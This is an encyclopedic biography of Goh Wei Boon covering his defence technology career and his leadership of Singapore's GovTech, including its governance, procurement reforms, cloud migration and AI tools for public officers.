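# Goh Wei Boon: public service career and leadership of Singapore's Government Technology Agency

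## GovTech and the job of its chief executive

Goh Wei Boon has been Chief Executive of the Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) since June 2023. He took the post after a long career in public service that included senior work in defence technology. GovTech builds and runs digital services and infrastructure for the Singapore government and oversees how the rest of the public sector buys and secures technology.

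### A statutory board and the people above its chief executive

GovTech is a statutory board, a public body that Singapore's Parliament sets up by law. It has its own board and chief executive, and it answers to a ministry but is not a department of it. It has existed in law since 1 October 2016, when the *Government Technology Agency Act 2016* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2016) took effect. The Act makes GovTech a body corporate, so it can sign contracts, hold property and go to court in its own name, according to Legal Wires' summary for legal practitioners, *Government Technology Agency Act 2016*.

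The Act refers to the agency's board as its "members", one of whom is the Chairperson. The members decide by vote at meetings and can delegate powers to committees or individuals. The Act covers the Chief Executive separately, in the part on personnel, along with officers and employees. It defines the Chief Executive only as the Chief Executive of the agency or anyone acting as such, so the definition doesn't show what Goh may decide alone. Goh both manages the agency and sits on its board. GovTech Singapore's *Our team* lists twelve board members as of October 2026. Eight come from outside government, including the chief operating officer of the bank DBS and a retired partner of the accounting firm KPMG. The other four, including Goh, are public officers.

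Section 8 of the Act lets the minister give GovTech directions, so the agency runs its own operations within policy that the government can impose. Jasmin Lau is the politician in charge of GovTech. She is also Acting Minister for Manpower and Senior Minister of State at its parent ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ms Jasmin LAU*. Lau answers for the agency in Parliament. In the March 2026 budget debate, she responded to a member's question about how GovTech was adopting AI in software development (Lau, 2026, *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). In August she defended the agency's job cuts in Parliament (Marketing-Interactive, *GovTech's workforce overhaul to strengthen digital services, says Jasmin Lau*).

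The Permanent Secretary, the most senior civil servant in a ministry, sits between the minister and the agency. At MDDI this is Chng Kai Fong, whom the ministry also lists as Permanent Secretary for Smart Nation and for cybersecurity in the Prime Minister's Office. Chng also chairs GovTech's board, so he leads the civil servants of the ministry and presides over the board, two formally separate bodies above the chief executive. Ng Chee Khern combined the roles of Permanent Secretary and board chair in 2017, and so did Joseph Leong, Chng's predecessor in both.

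In a speech to GovTech staff in May 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall*, Lau (2026) said that the agency's leaders had agreed on what it should become after about a year of discussion. She listed them in order of seniority as herself, Chng, Goh, and then the executive committee. GovTech's leaders therefore set its present direction jointly, and Lau does not single out Goh's contribution.

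### From the Infocomm Development Authority to MDDI

Government computing in Singapore is much older than GovTech. In the August 2016 debate on the agency's founding Bill, a speaker for the opposition Workers' Party (2016) recalled the National Computer Board, which dated from 1981 and was responsible for computerising the civil service. By 2016 the Infocomm Development Authority had that job, and the government decided to break the authority up. GovInsider's *Singapore launching Government Technology Organisation*, which uses an early name for GovTech, describes how the authority's Government Chief Information Office and Government Digital Services unit went to the new agency. The rest of the authority merged with the Media Development Authority to form the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the technology and media industries.

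Legal Wires' *Government Technology Agency Bill*, a summary of the debate, reports that ministers wanted a separate agency to bring together skills in application development, data science, government infrastructure, geospatial technology, cybersecurity and sensor networks. The new board launched on 7 October with a broader aim, to "spearhead the government's digital and data strategy", according to GovTech Singapore's *Newly launched GovTech to Transform Public Service Delivery* (2016).

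That strategic role soon narrowed. On 1 May 2017 GovTech moved from the Ministry of Communications and Information to the Prime Minister's Office, under a reorganisation set out in GovTech Singapore's *Formation of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017). It formed a single group with a new Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, which had staff from the finance ministry, the communications ministry and the Prime Minister's Office. The Office would plan and prioritise national projects, and GovTech became its "implementing agency". The official reason was to make government more integrated and responsive. In GovInsider's *Singapore appoints Puthucheary as GovTech Minister, Agency moves to Prime Minister's Office*, Vivian Balakrishnan, then the minister in charge of Smart Nation, expected that having policy, planning and implementation in one place would speed up the programmes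 for digital identity, electronic payments and a national sensor system.

GovTech returned to its old ministry in stages. On 12 September 2023 the government announced that the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group in the Prime Minister's Office would merge with the communications ministry's digital development functions, and the ministry began to administer the enlarged group on 23 October. MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (2023) explained that digital questions cut across portfolios, so one body could better advance "the full range of the digital agenda". The group formally stayed part of the Prime Minister's Office, and the ministry stressed that the status and structure of the statutory boards would not change. It gave no separate transfer date for GovTech, so 23 October 2023 is the best date for the handover of administration. The ministry took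 its present name in 2024, a change that MDDI (2024) described in a parliamentary answer as a natural progression from the merger. By January 2026 the government directory listed GovTech as a statutory board under MDDI.

The merger fell less than five months after Goh took office. It changed the ministry around him and left his agency's legal form alone.

### Smart Nation

Smart Nation, which began in late 2014, is Singapore's national programme for using digital technology in government, the economy and daily life. In the 2017 reorganisation, the government described the programme by listing its projects: data analysis to manage bus fleets, trials of self-driving vehicles, a digital identity for every resident, electronic payments, and a shared network through which agencies could use sensors.

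Smart Nation 2.0 followed in 2024 and replaced a list of platforms with the goals of Trust, Growth and Community. Joseph Leong, GovTech's chairman, wrote in the agency's 2024/2025 annual report, *Building a trusted digital future together*, that people now completed 99 per cent of government transactions digitally. With so little left to put online, the government could focus more on whether people were safe online and whether everyone could cope with digital services. Consistent with this reading, GovTech worked with the police that year to build a module for finding and removing scammers' online accounts. The number of accounts and other scam tools that the authorities disrupted rose from over 33,300 in 2023 to over 74,100 in 2024.

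Lau said in May 2026 that Smart Nation had become a promise that government would keep up with its citizens, including those who do not dare to deal with it online. She had just opened a service centre in Ang Mo Kio, an ageing housing estate, where residents talk at a counter to staff who use systems that GovTech built.

### What GovTech does

According to the Singapore Government Directory's *Government Technology Agency*, GovTech builds and operates technology and also regulates other public bodies' use of it.

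Residents encounter GovTech's work through digital services, which the agency usually builds with the ministry that owns the policy. With the Ministry of Health, for example, it replaced three old healthcare claims systems, some of them four decades old, with one platform that handles about 30,000 claims a day from more than 1,500 institutions. The ministry decides what the schemes cover, but the engineering limits how quickly policy can take effect. GovTech Singapore reported that new health initiatives could now go live in two to three months, compared with up to a year before.

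Shared infrastructure, such as cloud hosting, secure logins and payment processing, is less visible. Many agencies can use these components instead of building their own. In her March speech Lau compared them to LEGO bricks, which are useful only if the connectors stay the same. Her example was the Health Sciences Authority, which needed a new system when it stepped up enforcement against vaping. It built one from existing government tools, including a case management system, and had it running in three weeks. Lau told GovTech staff in May that she wanted more of them to do this foundational work, which she thought had more effect than new apps but got less praise.

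GovTech may buy technology on a ministry's behalf while also writing the standards that the purchase must meet. The Bill that created it, as quoted in Parliament by the Workers' Party speaker, empowered it to "undertake the procurement of infocomm technology" for the public sector. It also empowered GovTech to issue directives, codes, standards and guidelines on how public bodies design and use their systems.

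GovTech's data protection role covers only the public sector. When the old authority split in 2016, IMDA took on general responsibility for personal data protection. A separate law, the Public Sector (Governance) Act, governs data sharing within government. Parliament amended it in January 2026 to make sharing easier and to protect data that goes to outside partners such as social service agencies, according to *Stronger safeguards for data, faster and more effective services for Singaporeans* (2026) in Petir, the ruling party's magazine. Lau spoke for the changes.

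The founding Act gives GovTech its strongest powers in cybersecurity. Under Part 7, GovTech can issue directives to ministries, departments and other statutory boards on the security and reliability of their systems, monitor compliance, require remedies and demand information. Part 8 covers "public entities", which are corporate bodies outside the public sector proper that provide an essential service and receive government support for it. GovTech has less power over these entities because the scheme relies on a request from the responsible minister and arrangements with the entity, according to Legal Wires. In the year to March 2025, GovTech also engaged ethical hackers, who found 138 valid vulnerabilities in 18 government systems.

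The government directory describes GovTech as "the lead agency" for Smart Nation and public sector digital transformation, while GovTech's own annual report describes it as "one of the lead agencies". The annual report's wording is closer to how authority appeared to be divided in November 2026.

### Where the chief executive's authority stops

In November 2026, MDDI's senior management includes three officers with government-wide titles in fields where GovTech also works. None of them appears on GovTech's executive committee.

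He Ruimin, the Government Chief AI Officer, has the clearest remit. He heads the National AI Group, which is part of MDDI according to the Singapore Government Directory's *National AI Group*. His work includes developing and implementing the national AI strategy, according to SCAI's *Ruimin HE* (2025), a conference profile. Setting that strategy is therefore not Goh's job. It is less clear who is responsible for getting public officers to use AI. A recruitment notice on Careers@Gov, the government's jobs site, advertised a post in He's group "driving AI adoption and innovation across the Singapore Government", but Lau told GovTech staff that spreading good use of AI across the public service was their responsibility too. Plausibly, He's group sets aims and GovTech supplies tools and expertise, but neither statement confirms this.

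Sim Feng-Ji is Government Chief Digital Transformation Officer. MDDI gives his title but not his duties, so what he decides must be inferred from his previous job. MDDI's *Senior Management* lists him as Deputy Secretary (Digital Government) in 2025, and he presented the government's digital blueprint abroad in that role (Sim, 2025, *Navigating the Digital Frontier*). The ministry's digital government group shapes strategy and policy and helps agencies redesign their work, according to MDDI's job notice *Assistant Director / Senior Assistant Director (AI Transformation), SNDG*. Sim's new title suggests that he still works on how agencies change, though his successor as Deputy Secretary, Bernard Toh, now holds the formal digital government post.

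Toh is also one of Goh's three deputies. He runs two GovTech groups, one for digital transformation and one for strategy, corporate affairs and governance, while serving under Chng at the ministry. Another deputy, Justiin Ang, is the government's chief information security officer and is also a deputy chief executive of the Cyber Security Agency. Both deputies therefore answer to other superiors as well as Goh. Such double posts can also bring policy and engineering together. CNA's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities, will continue to support retrenched officers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for this at GovTech's tenth anniversary dinner on 5 November, saying that policymakers and technologists need to work together much earlier.

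Chan Cheow Hoe, an earlier government-wide technology officer, also did not report to GovTech's chief executive in that role. When he became Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, he reported directly to Permanent Secretary Ng Chee Khern and remained a deputy chief executive of GovTech, according to MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints Government Chief Digital Technology Officer*.

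Li Hongyi, the Government Chief Product Officer, is the hardest to place on an organisation chart. MDDI publishes no duties for this title either. In 2019 he founded Open Government Products, an experimental team that has developed more than 40 products, including the parking app ParkingSG and the voucher system RedeemSG, according to the journalist Melissa Goh's *Inside Singapore's government team that kills its own products* (2026). The Singapore Government Directory's *Open Government Products* lists the team as a department of GovTech, which would put it under Goh Wei Boon. But in Open Government Products' *Our leadership*, dated July 2026, Li is its director and the team "also reports to" a supervisory panel of Lau, Chng and Toh. The panel includes Goh Wei Boon's deputy but not Goh himself.

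## Education, defence technology posts and appointment to GovTech

Goh's official biographies list only Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) posts before GovTech, and the ministry discloses little about its technical work. The biographies give the same degrees and job titles but very few dates, so parts of his chronology must be inferred.

### Studies in Japan and the United States

Goh has a Bachelor of Information Science from the University of Tsukuba in Japan and a Master of Information Systems Management, with Highest Distinction, from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. GovTech's *Opening Remarks*, a speaker page from April 2024, describes him as a "PSC Scholar". The Public Service Commission (PSC) gives this scholarship to students it wants to bring into government, and looks for leadership potential as well as good school results. For a degree abroad, the PSC pays tuition fees,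 a return airfare and living allowances. In return, the scholar must work in the public service for a set number of years, an obligation known in Singapore as a bond.

The scholar's bond is currently four years for a first degree in Singapore, five for one in a non-English-speaking country and six for one in an English-speaking country. A student who went to Tsukuba today would therefore have a five-year bond. Goh probably signed his agreement in the early 1990s, when the terms may have been different.

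PSC awarded only 54 scholarships in 2024: 22 for public administration, 23 for professional services and nine for the armed forces and police. Public administration scholars take on different roles across government, while professional services scholars, such as engineers, have a particular agency to return to from the start. Goh's long run of technical posts in one ministry looks more like the professional services track, but his biographies don't mention a track, and the scheme may not have had the same divisions when he joined it.

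GovTech mentions the scholarship together with the Tsukuba degree, so the scholarship presumably paid for that degree. It is less clear how Goh paid for Carnegie Mellon. Undergraduate scholars can ask the PSC to let them go on to a master's degree, and the PSC also has a separate master's scholarship with a three-year bond, according to AskGov's *What is the study duration and bond period for the PSC scholarships?* Goh could have used either route, if both existed then, or had other support. His biographies give no year for either degree, so he may have gone to Carnegie Mellon straight from Tsukuba or some years into his career.

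Goh completed the Stanford Executive Program in 2022, according to GovWare's *Goh Wei Boon*, a speaker profile for a cybersecurity conference in October 2025. The program is a short general management course for senior executives and does not lead to a degree. It is the only part of his education with a public date.

### Twenty-seven years in public service

MDDI's *Leadership change in GovTech* (2023), which announced Goh's move to the agency, states that he had spent 27 years in the public service. Counting back from March 2023 gives a start in about 1996, but this is an inference because the announcement did not name his first employer or explain what the 27 years included. If Goh had a five-year bond and began serving it in 1996, he was free to leave in about 2001 and stayed for two more decades.

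His only publicly known MINDEF title from before he became a chief executive is Director, Technical Projects. GovTech wrote that in this and other posts he delivered "critical technical capabilities" and helped to lay a foundation for sustaining them over the long term. It did not name any systems or give budgets or team sizes, so outsiders can't judge how large the jobs were.

Goh received the Public Administration Medal (Silver) in 2015, which GovTech links to his contributions in defence and security. He probably received it at a National Day Awards ceremony on 8 November 2015, where, according to MINDEF, President Tony Tan Keng Yam gave awards to 14 people from MINDEF and the armed forces. At least eleven of the 14 were military officers, so a civilian technologist would have been in a small minority.

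### The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies

Goh's last post at MINDEF was Chief Executive of the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), a technical agency inside the ministry, set up in 2003. Teo Chee Hean, who was defence minister at the time, gave the reasons for creating it in *Speech by Senior Minister and Coordinating Minister for National Security Teo Chee Hean* (2023). The internet had changed how people handled sensitive information, and Singapore faced new threats from terrorists and hackers. MINDEF decided it needed its own people to do applied research and build tools to fit its needs.

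CSIT develops tools for cyber defence, counter-terrorism and countering hostile information operations, according to CSIT's *About us*. Its staff analyse data to find possible threats, carry out technical investigations and pass intelligence to other agencies. They also build secure digital systems for public sector bodies outside defence.

Teo gave some examples of CSIT's work, which is unusual for an agency that works mostly in the background. CSIT had built ACUBE, a system that analyses malicious software and helps identify who is behind it, so that investigators can respond faster. It had also worked with the Cyber Security Agency after the 2020 discovery of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The two agencies looked for breaches in Singapore and found no sign of harm to government systems or critical infrastructure. Other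 CSIT tools use machine learning to help security agencies find extremist propaganda and disinformation online.

Teo credited this work to CSIT, not to Goh. No official source says when Goh took over CSIT, so it is unknown whether he was in charge during the SolarWinds investigation. GovTech's biography links his 2015 medal to his earlier MINDEF posts, which may mean that he moved to CSIT in 2015 or later, but the wording is too loose to be sure. He was its chief executive by 30 March 2023.

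In its 2023 announcement, MDDI went further than Teo, stating that under Goh's leadership CSIT had "grown to be a key national agency" that served cyber defence, counter-terrorism and other critical needs. This is the only specific official claim about his record there. It appeared without staff numbers or a named project in a press release introducing him as the head of another agency. The claim is good evidence that the government valued his time at CSIT, but it does little to establish how much the agency changed under him.

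Recruitment is the only management problem from those years on which some of Goh's own views are recorded. At CSIT's anniversary on 12 May 2023, Teo said Goh had told him that CSIT had done quite well at attracting and developing young talent, but that Singapore needed many more such people. National figures were consistent with this. Singapore's resident technology workforce had grown by 40 per cent in five years, yet employers still had around 9,000 vacancies in September 2022, after a year of layoffs. In MINDEF's *SM Teo*, a news release about the event, Goh said he wanted people with a passion for technology "who have a heart for the nation".

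CSIT responded partly by training people itself. Its new Cyber Traineeship Programme paid graduates and mid-career workers without formal cybersecurity training to take a seven-month course. They learned Python programming, penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and network forensics. Those who finished got a permanent job at CSIT. The agency planned to train close to 100 people in three years. Goh left less than three weeks after the launch, so his successors ran nearly all of the programme. Darren Teo now heads the agency, according to the Singapore Government Directory's *Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies*.

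### The appointment in 2023

The government announced on 30 March 2023 that Goh would become Chief Executive of GovTech, and he took up the post on 1 June 2023. He replaced Kok Ping Soon, who left the same day to run the Singapore Business Federation.

Joseph Leong, then the agency's chairman and Permanent Secretary, called Goh "deeply passionate about technology and its impact for public good". He expected Goh to build on Kok's work and to keep strengthening GovTech and the digital capabilities it gave the rest of government, in preparation for "the next bound of Digital Government and Smart Nation". Leong did not publicly set targets or explain why the government had chosen someone from defence.

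Goh moved between agencies that already worked together. CSIT and GovTech defended government systems alongside the Ministry of Home Affairs, the Cyber Security Agency and the armed forces' Digital and Intelligence Service. Teo said CSIT's part in protecting citizens' data remained crucial as the government put more services online. GovTech serves a different audience, however. Millions of residents use its services and can complain when they fail, whereas CSIT builds mainly for security agencies, which have reasons to keep quiet about its tools.

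### How his predecessors reached the job

GovTech had two chief executives before Goh, each from a different part of government. Jacqueline Poh became managing director of GovTech's predecessor, the Infocomm Development Authority, in 2013 and moved to GovTech in 2016. She stayed until the end of April 2018, about a year and a half after its launch.

Kok, a policy official, came from the Ministry of Manpower, where as a deputy secretary he oversaw workplace safety, workers' skills development and the ministry's digitalisation, according to MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints new Chief Executive* (2018). He had earlier worked in trade, tourism and economic development, and had been a senior director at the National Security Co-ordination Centre in the Prime Minister's Office. His national security experience was therefore in coordinating agencies, whereas Goh's was in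 building the tools they use. Kok led GovTech for just over five years.

Ng Chee Khern, who chaired the board in 2018, thanked Poh for making GovTech "bold and prepared to take risks" and welcomed Kok as a person who cares for people. Leong, the chairman when Goh was appointed, emphasised Goh's passion for technology. These compliments match the three careers, though praise in a press release is weak evidence of why anyone was appointed. The government chose Goh, whose known posts were all technical, to succeed Kok, a manager with a wide background in policy.

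Goh also arrived with a record that is harder for the public to check than Poh's or Kok's. MDDI cited products from Poh's time, such as the OneService app and Parking.sg. From Kok's time, it listed the contact-tracing systems TraceTogether and SafeEntry, a commercial cloud service for government agencies, a shared set of software components and a central cybersecurity operations centre. It named no product for Goh, at least partly because of secrecy.

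Besides those systems, Goh inherited a Digital Academy that Kok had set up to train public officers and a competency framework Kok had set up for recruiting and developing GovTech's own staff. Government cloud services and cybersecurity operations were close to CSIT's fields, so Goh had relevant experience in those areas from the start.

### Board seats

Goh's seat on GovTech's board seems to come with the post of chief executive, since Kok also had a seat while in that post, which the agency renewed from October 2020, according to GovTech (2020).

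Outside GovTech, Goh sits on the Management Board of NUS-ISS, the Institute of Systems Science at the National University of Singapore, which trains people for technology and digital leadership jobs. Khoong Chan Meng is the institute's chief executive officer and Janet Ang chairs the board, according to NUS-ISS's *Our Management Board*. Other members include senior people from technology companies such as NCS, Accenture and Oracle. Kok, who now heads the Singapore Business Federation, is also a member, which suggests that a seat does not depend on running GovTech. NUS-ISS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) also mentions Goh, but the institute does not say when he joined the board.

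### Career dates

| Date | Post or event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1996 | Enters the public service | Inferred from the "27 years" that MDDI gave in March 2023 |
| Not public | Degrees from Tsukuba and Carnegie Mellon | No years in his official biographies |
| Not public | Director, Technical Projects, MINDEF | No dates in his official biographies |
| 2015 | Public Administration Medal (Silver) | GovTech |
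| Start not public; in post by 30 March 2023 | Chief Executive, CSIT | MDDI |
| 2022 | Completes the Stanford Executive Program | GovWare |
| 30 March 2023 | Government announces his move to GovTech | MDDI |
| 1 June 2023 | Becomes Chief Executive of GovTech | MDDI |
| By 2025 | Member of the NUS-ISS Management Board | NUS-ISS |
| 19 October 2026 | Still chief executive and board member of GovTech | GovTech Singapore |

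## Digital services, industry contracts and AI since 2023

Goh's public record is much fuller from 2023 on, because GovTech's chief executive regularly speaks to technology companies, public officers and the press. He has talked mostly about rules that slow projects, how the government buys technology and, increasingly, how officials can use AI safely.

### "Solve the right problems"

Goh's most personal interview is Global Government Forum's *Solving the right problems*, published ahead of a conference in London in March 2025. He said he had benefited from a well-run country and a good education, and felt he should contribute to Singapore directly. He added that public service gave him the chance to work on national digital projects that help citizens and businesses, which describes GovTech better than his defence posts. He also said he would be a sportsman if he weren't a civil servant.

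Goh described red tape and silos as one of the biggest challenges in digital government. Technology has to work across agencies, whose structures and policies can slow it down. He wanted policies that fulfil their intent without being too onerous, and cited GovTech's streamlined security policies as his one example of success.

The best advice Goh had received was to "solve the right problems", because people easily get caught up in technical complexity and lose sight of what makes a difference. He also favoured people who experiment, fail fast and try again. Because a government can't let every system fail fast, the security reform loosens the rules first for systems where a failure would do little harm.

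He returned to the subject of experiments in a keynote to public officers on 13 November 2025, which GovTech (2025) summarised. He said officers should use AI to automate repetitive tasks and spend the time saved on new ideas. He also promoted "vibe-coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and an AI model writes it. This lets a licensing officer or teacher who knows a problem well build a working prototype without being a programmer. Goh told leaders to make it safe for staff to try things. Lau, who spoke before him, focused more on replacing old systems and improving the quality of government data.

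In the year to March 2025, the government's LAUNCH! innovation programme collected more than 600 ideas and produced 26 prototypes, according to GovTech Singapore. GovTech's own hackathon, {build}, drew about 600 people in 2025. Two of its projects were in school trials by June 2026, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026), a reprint of a Straits Times interview with Goh. Mark.ly helps teachers in 18 schools mark handwritten English, geography and history scripts. About 300 students practise Mandarin, Malay or Tamil with LangBuddy, a voice chatbot.

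### Buying technology from industry

Companies developed or helped develop more than 80 per cent of Singapore's government systems, according to Goh's slides for the 2024 Industry Engagement, an annual event for vendors. GovTech projected S$3.3 billion of technology procurement for the 2024 financial year. Of this, S$2.1 billion was for infrastructure, up from S$1.3 billion a year earlier, and S$1.2 billion was for applications.

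GovTech had previously called the event an industry briefing. According to *Cheaper, faster, better* (Hirdaramani, 2024), Goh said the new name reflected "a two-way conversation". He wanted government products to be cheaper, quicker to build and better to use. His slides listed four pressures on the government: rising costs, systems that must not go down, cyberattacks, and a growing number of old systems to modernise. He told reporters that the budget for projects developed with companies would stay the same, so GovTech would have to meet its needs by being more efficient and simplifying its requirements.

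The first procurement change affected bulk tenders, in which the government approves a group of vendors and many agencies then buy from them. These contracts used to have an end date. Companies that missed a tender had to wait until then to join, and existing vendors had to reapply. In 2024, GovTech introduced "perpetual and dynamic contracting" for selected bulk tenders. These contracts have no end date. Vendors stay on them as long as they comply with the terms, and the government can add new vendors at any time. This saves paperwork, but competition now depends on how readily officials add new vendors.

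The government also planned to try "Tender Lite", a type of tender with fewer contract clauses, for technology contracts. It was already using Tender Lite for general goods and services worth between S$90,000 and S$1 million. Small companies without legal departments probably benefit most from the shorter contracts.

GovTech next turned to the security requirements in IM8, a government rulebook that sets the controls public sector technology must meet, such as how to manage access or keep records. It began with low-risk systems, planning to cut the number of controls by 60 per cent and reduce the audit requirements for more than 1,000 systems. It would then review the rules for medium- and high-risk systems.

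The new IM8 is the clearest case of Goh announcing a reform and later reporting it in operation. By April 2026 he could describe its different levels of controls for different levels of risk. Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* explains how it works. System owners choose controls to suit their system on an online portal GovTech launched in 2024. The portal turns the written rules into a format computers can read, and two GovTech platforms, CloudSCAPE and CodeSCAPE, use it to check systems against the rules. Owners can run these checks every day instead of waiting for a yearly audit.

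When agencies hire companies to test their security, GovTech now sorts the companies into tiers by capability so that the most critical services get the best testers. Goh said the idea was "not just to go for the lowest quote", since advanced testing takes more expertise and can cost more.

GovTech also tries to save money by getting agencies and vendors to reuse the shared components described earlier, which it calls the SG Tech Stack. Goh's slides put the stack's share of projected spending on new application projects at 19 per cent in the 2022 financial year, 32 per cent in 2023 and 54 per cent in 2024. A few large projects could change these shares a lot. GovTech (2026) gives SG Culture Pass as an example of what reuse can do. Agencies combined more than ten GovTech products and had the nationwide scheme running in 11 months.

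Goh made a similar case for partnership in cybersecurity in April 2025, saying that government supplies the context and points out the gaps, and companies bring products to fill them (GovInsider, *Cybersecurity is a team sport, says GovTech’s CE at STACKx Cybersecurity debut*, 2025). A month later, Industry Engagement offered companies 20-minute individual meetings with agencies that had published problems they wanted solved (GovTech, *Industry Engagement 2025 (14 May 2025)*, 2025). Goh gave the keynote that year and was again on the programme as keynote speaker on 19 May 2026 (GovTech, *Industry Engagement (IE) 2026*, 2026).

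### Moving systems to the cloud

GovTech has been moving government systems to commercial cloud services run by companies such as Amazon. By December 2023, 79 per cent of eligible systems had moved, above the 70 per cent target GovTech set in 2020. Goh presented this figure in 2024, but most of those systems had moved before his tenure. His slides show that the share rose from 38 per cent in March 2021 to 51 per cent in March 2022 and 66 per cent in March 2023, about two months before he took office.

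An agency can copy a system to the cloud almost unchanged, which is quick but brings few of the cloud's benefits, or it can adapt or rewrite the system. By the end of 2023, agencies had copied 16 per cent of eligible systems, adapted 30 per cent, rewritten 26 per cent and replaced 7 per cent. Goh encouraged agencies to do the harder kinds of migration, to split large systems into smaller parts and to change them a little at a time.

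GovTech also emptied the government's old private cloud before retiring it. It worked with 41 agencies to move 213 systems to newer platforms, according to its figures from March 2025. The move took more than two years, so it must have started before Goh joined, though he led the agency for much of it.

### Satisfaction with digital services

Goh's slides also showed that citizens' satisfaction with government digital services rose from 73 per cent in 2016 to 83 per cent in 2023. Earlier surveys show that this rise had happened by 2019. Satisfaction reached 78 per cent in 2018, according to GovTech's *More Citizens and Businesses Satisfied with Government Digital Services* (2019), and 86 per cent in 2019, under Kok, according to its *More users pleased with user friendly government digital services, says poll* (2020).

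| Year | Citizens satisfied | Businesses satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 73% | 64% |
| 2018 | 78% | 69% |
| 2019 | 86% | 77% |
| 2023 | 83% | 83% |

Citizen satisfaction in 2023 was three points below an earlier peak. With about 1,500 people in each survey, that drop is only slightly larger than chance could produce, so satisfaction may have levelled off. Businesses were more satisfied in 2023 than in 2019.

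Neither result is a good measure of Goh's performance. Interviewers collected the 2023 answers between October 2023 and February 2024, according to GovTech's *Our KPIs*. He had been in the job for four months when they started, so people were mostly judging services that he had inherited.

GovTech's figures for individual services can also make the benefits sound larger than they are. Employers once had to deal with up to nine online forms to manage the levy for a single foreign worker. GovTech and the Ministry of Manpower combined these into one service, which checks for errors as employers type and has cut monthly rejections due to mistakes by 53 per cent. GovTech reported that the service saves employers more than 20,000 hours a year. Spread over more than 300,000 employers, that is about four minutes each, so the fall in rejected payments is probably the bigger benefit.

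Digital transactions were at 99 per cent in 2022, and Tan (2026) gave the same figure in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference*. At a public discussion on ageing on 29 May 2025, Goh said that residents who can't redeem government vouchers by phone can get help printing them at community centres. The government was also considering letting people authorise someone else to use Singpass, the national digital identity, for them. An elderly parent could then let a child handle transactions, according to Mothership's *S'pore working on making govt services accessible to less digitally savvy elderly* (2025).

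Goh also talked about scams, which had cost people in Singapore about S$1.1 billion in 2024. Older people lost the most money on average, though they were not the largest group of victims. He said Singapore wanted to use AI to find and block malicious websites. GovTech has since tried a different approach, releasing a test version of Pango, an Android app that uses AI on the user's phone to spot suspicious messages, in November 2026, according to GovTech's *Media*.

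### AI tools for public officers

Pair is a chatbot for public officers, similar to ChatGPT but secure enough for government work. Open Government Products, Li Hongyi's team, launched it in 2023. In October 2024 Chang Sau Sheong, GovTech's chief technology officer, said that about 55,000 officers used it, half of them actively. By May 2025 MDDI counted about 100,000 users, according to a Straits Times article. In June 2026 GovTech told The Straits Times that more than half of Singapore's 150,000 public officers used Pair regularly. If "actively" and "regularly" mean much the same, the number of habitual users grew from about 27,500 to more than 75,000 in 20 months.

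The time Pair saves is harder to estimate. Joseph Leong, then GovTech's chairman, wrote in the 2024/2025 annual report that Pair saved an average of 50 minutes per task in coding, writing and data analysis. Many chatbot tasks would take less than 50 minutes by hand, so this average is probably based on a selection of longer tasks.

AIBots lets officers make and share chatbots without writing code. An officer might build one to answer colleagues' questions about leave or guide them through buying equipment. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, said in May 2025 that officers had created thousands of experimental chatbots this way. AIBots later won a government award for cooperation between agencies, according to GovTech's *Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026). GovTech also trained more than 1,000 officers from 87 agencies in a 12-week AI course, where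 they built over 100 working prototypes.

Transcribe turns recorded speech into text. Government call centres use it so that staff don't have to write up each call from memory. Leong reported that it cut documentation time by 72 per cent, or about 99 seconds a call. These figures imply that staff used to spend about 138 seconds on each call's notes (99 ÷ 0.72) and now spend about 39, which saves about 27 hours per 1,000 calls. This measurement is more useful than the one for Pair because it covers a single repeated task, although it doesn't show whether the notes are as accurate as before.

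GovTech measured all these results itself. Its savings figures for Pair and Transcribe date from March 2025 or earlier, and it published its next annual report in October 2026.

### Testing and filtering AI applications

Agencies that build their own AI applications have to stop them from giving harmful answers or leaking personal data. GovTech offers two tools for this on a platform called AI Guardian. One of them, Litmus, runs an application through a set of safety tests, some specific to Singapore, and assesses its risks so that developers can fix its weaknesses.

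Sentinel checks text while people are using the application. Its filters, some built by GovTech and some open source, can catch both attempts to misuse a chatbot and unsafe replies. Goh said in April 2026 that Sentinel was built into the commercial language models that agencies can use through PlatformAI, GovTech's service for building AI applications. GovTech's product page, *Sentinel*, still labels it a "proof of concept", so it may be less mature than his description suggests.

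Filters made abroad may miss abuse in Singlish, the local form of English, which borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GovTech therefore trained its own filter, LionGuard. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* states that the second version also covers Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. In the annual report, Leong presented Litmus and Sentinel as ways to keep public trust while AI advances.

### Goh on the risks of AI

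National AI strategy is He Ruimin's job, so Goh speaks about AI mostly in terms of tools and security. By April 2026 Goh was also Government Chief Digital Technology Officer at MDDI, a government-wide title that Chan Cheow Hoe had held before him.

The programme for the GovWare cybersecurity conference listed Goh as the only speaker for a keynote on 23 October 2025. GovWare's *Using AI* (2025) describes the planned topics, including AI models that make things up, AI agents that cause serious errors, and attackers who use AI. No public record of what he said has been found.

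Goh gave the keynote at GovTech's cybersecurity conference on 17 April 2026. According to the summary in GovTech's *STACKx Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), putting services online had given attackers many more targets, and AI brought risks the government was still learning to handle. Goh nevertheless said that avoiding AI was no longer an option. He said GovTech had issued a standard on the common threats to AI agents and how to secure them, and had set up a basic AI security course for every officer in its Cyber Security Group. He added that people must still decide what to use the technology for and why.

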